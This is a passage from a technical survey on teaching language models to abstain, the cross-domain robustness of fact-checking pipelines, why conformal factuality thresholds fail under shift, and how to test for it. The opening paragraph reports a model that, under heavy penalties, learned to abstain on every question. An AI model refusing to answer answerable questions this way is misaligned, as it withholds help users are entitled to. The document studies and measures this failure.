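Only 12.4% of the questions in the easier half of TimeQA were unanswerable, so a model that couldn't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones needed an average of only 0.14 points for answering to score better than abstaining. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share to 50%, the model needed a full point, and it ended up always abstaining, much like the collapse described earlier.

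Liang and colleagues avoided both extremes. About 30% of their training questions were unanswerable, and declining an answerable question lost a point. Refusing everything would have earned at most 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points per question, not counting the formatting bonus. Answering everything earned nothing on the unanswerable questions, so the scoring favored learning to tell the two kinds of question apart.

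The two studies also differ in their training data. Abstain-R1's fine-tuning examples came from mathematics, medicine, ethics and several other fields, while TimeQA covers one kind of problem. A model trained only on TimeQA can learn to look for conflicting dates, which is little help with an exam question. The NQ-Open experiment required a different skill, judging whether the model knew a particular fact. A question's wording can show that a quantity is missing, but usually not whether the model has learned someone's birthday. So a model that learns to abstain when information is missing may not abstain when it doesn't know a fact.

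### Claim checking in new domains

No published experiment seems to compare a claim-checking pipeline with an abstention-trained model under the same change in questions, so it is unclear which copes better. A developer can swap a pipeline's sources without retraining the model, which could be an advantage, but pipelines tested alone often do much worse in a new domain.

Usmanova and colleagues tested the two top systems from a 2025 fact-checking contest, SANCTUARY and AIC CTU, on four kinds of claim. AVeriTeC, the contest's own dataset, contains political and social claims. SciFact contains biomedical claims written by experts, ClimateFEVER contains climate claims checked against Wikipedia, and ClimateCheck contains climate claims from social media. These are the macro-F1 scores:

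| Claims | SANCTUARY | AIC CTU | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| ClimateFEVER | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| ClimateCheck | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The datasets differ in their number of possible verdicts, so comparing each score with guessing is more useful than comparing the raw scores. On ClimateCheck, neither system appears to beat guessing. But the main results give SANCTUARY 0.31 there, which doesn't match the 0.51 average of the paper's separate scores for each verdict. Either figure is far below its SciFact score.

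Much of it probably comes from the search for evidence. SANCTUARY's first five results included 65% of the relevant documents for SciFact but only 12% for ClimateCheck. It had to search about 394,000 scientific abstracts for ClimateCheck, compared with 5,000 for SciFact. ClimateCheck's claims were also worded less like the sources. For example, one post used slang and a hashtag to say that the ice caps were disappearing fast, and the search returned an unrelated paper about sea surface temperature.

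A stronger verifier doesn't fix this. Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same prompt with different evidence. On 63 AVeriTeC claims, it was right 81% of the time with no evidence, 38% with passages from a simple word-matching search, and 87% with passages chosen by people. The claims came from fact-checking websites, so the model may have seen some of the verdicts in training, which would inflate the 81%. But the drop to 38% still shows that poor evidence can badly mislead a strong model.

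Letting the model request a second search raised its accuracy on AVeriTeC to 48%. On 55 ClimateCheck claims, accuracy fell from 60% to 56%, a difference of only two claims.

Vinod and Erk report a better result from applying their pipeline, built around biomedical claims, to ClimateFEVER with the same prompts and thresholds. It reached a balanced accuracy of 73.8%, compared with 69.1% for its small verifier alone. Its lead over the verifier shrank from about seven points on biomedical claims to five, but it still beat every other system they tested.

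The two studies used the same collection of climate claims but gave the systems very different tasks. Vinod and Erk supplied five relevant Wikipedia sentences with each claim and left out claims without a clear verdict. Usmanova and colleagues made the systems find their own evidence and kept the unclear claims. The ability to judge a claim may therefore transfer fairly well to a new domain when the right evidence is supplied, while the ability to find that evidence transfers badly.

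### Other languages and recent events

A verifier can also fail when the evidence is in an unfamiliar language. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave two small models from 2024 claims in four languages, each with a professional fact-checking article from which another model had removed the verdict. The last two rows show the results after machine translation of the claims into English:

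| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Greek, translated | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian, translated | 50.5% | 42.6% |

Translation recovered much of the loss for Llama but less for Qwen. Most of the claims were false and none was true, so these figures mainly measure how often each model rejected a claim. A verifier that rejected everything would have scored very well, and the test can't measure false alarms. Larger current models may have much smaller gaps between languages.

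Shah also damaged the evidence in several ways. Altering details in 40% of the affected sentences, starting with those closest to the claim, cut Llama's accuracy in English from 80% to 22%. Deleting the closest sentences at the same rate cut it only to 56%. This suggests that sources with wrong details may reduce a pipeline's accuracy more than sources that barely cover the topic.

Good sources may not exist yet for recent events. In Akhter and colleagues' breaking-news dataset, annotators with news articles from within two days of each event could not settle 34% of the atomic claims, so updating the document collection would not have helped at the time.

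### Why conformal guarantees lapse

A conformal guarantee holds only if new answers resemble the ones used to set the threshold. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.66 removed every false claim from eight of the nine labelled answers. Suppose that on a new topic every false claim scores 0.1 higher. The same threshold would now remove every false claim from only six of the nine, and the developer would have to raise it to 0.76 to get back to eight. The higher threshold would also delete more true claims unless their scores had risen too.

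A filter can miss its target even when the questions stay the same, if a different model writes the claims. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* describes a filter whose threshold was set using claims written by GPT-4. On claims from Qwen3-4B, the share of answers without errors could fall below the target, especially when the target was high.

The same model can produce a different pattern of scores when its settings change. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets with different temperatures, which control how random the output is, and different levels of quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. The system looked substantially more reliable when tested with the settings used for calibration than it was after those settings changed.

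A new prompt can have the same effect. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a selector had a risk limit of 10%. Risk was 7.8% with a more formally worded prompt, but asking the model to reason first raised it to 20.3%. Recalibrating the threshold on examples that used the reasoning prompt lowered risk to 6.7%. The researchers estimate that this takes a few hundred labelled examples and no retraining.

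The calibration examples have to come from the new conditions. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) studied a system that flags unsupported citations for review. Its guarantee held only if the bad citations used for calibration resembled those that came up in use. Recalibrating on bad citations from actual use restored the guarantee, but people then had to review more of the output.

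The number of labels determines how close a particular threshold is likely to come to its target. If the scores have no ties and the target is 1 − α, the success rate varies between calibration samples of size n with a standard deviation of about

√(α(1 − α) / (n + 2)).

For a target of 80%, that is 7.7 percentage points with 25 labelled answers and 2.8 points with 200. Labelling 200 short answers is quick, but 200 biographies with 30 claims each require 6,000 verdicts. Recalibration also doesn't improve the ranking of the claims, so a pipeline that scores claims poorly on the new topic would still have to delete most of the text.

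### How to test for a change

Splitting a dataset at random puts similar questions in both halves, so it can't show how a system will cope with unfamiliar ones. A better test for either approach has five steps:

1. **Hold out whole domains.** If the system has to work on medicine and law, keep every legal question out of training and calibration, then repeat the test with medicine. Test rare subjects, later events, unanswerable questions and new answering models separately, so that a failure has a clear cause. Any test of unanswerable questions should include answerable ones too.
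2. **Freeze the system.** Choose the prompts, splitter, sources, verifier, model weights and threshold using only the remaining domains.
3. **Run it on the held-out domain with the threshold fixed.** Report coverage, risk and utility, along with the zero that a system would score by never answering. For long answers, also report how many supported claims remain.
4. **Check some of the grades by hand in each domain.** Automatic grading can be less accurate on unfamiliar answers, as it was on NQ-Open.
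5. **Recalibrate on a separate sample from the new domain and test again.** This shows whether a new threshold is enough to fix the problem.

Suppose a system with a threshold of 75% answers 300 of 1,000 legal questions and gets 90 wrong. Its coverage is 30%, its risk is 30%, and its utility on the τ scale is 0.30 × (0.70 − 0.75) = −0.015, which is worse than never answering. After recalibration, it answers 150 questions and gets 30 wrong, which raises its utility to 0.15 × (0.80 − 0.75) = +0.0075. The scores were still useful for ranking answers, and the main problem was the old threshold. If no threshold had brought the utility above zero, the developer would have needed better confidence scores, better sources or a better model.

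The test also needs many questions, because a cautious system answers few of them. At 9.5% coverage, 500 questions yield only about 48 answers, so a measured risk of 43% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. Reducing that margin to five points would take nearly 4,000 questions.
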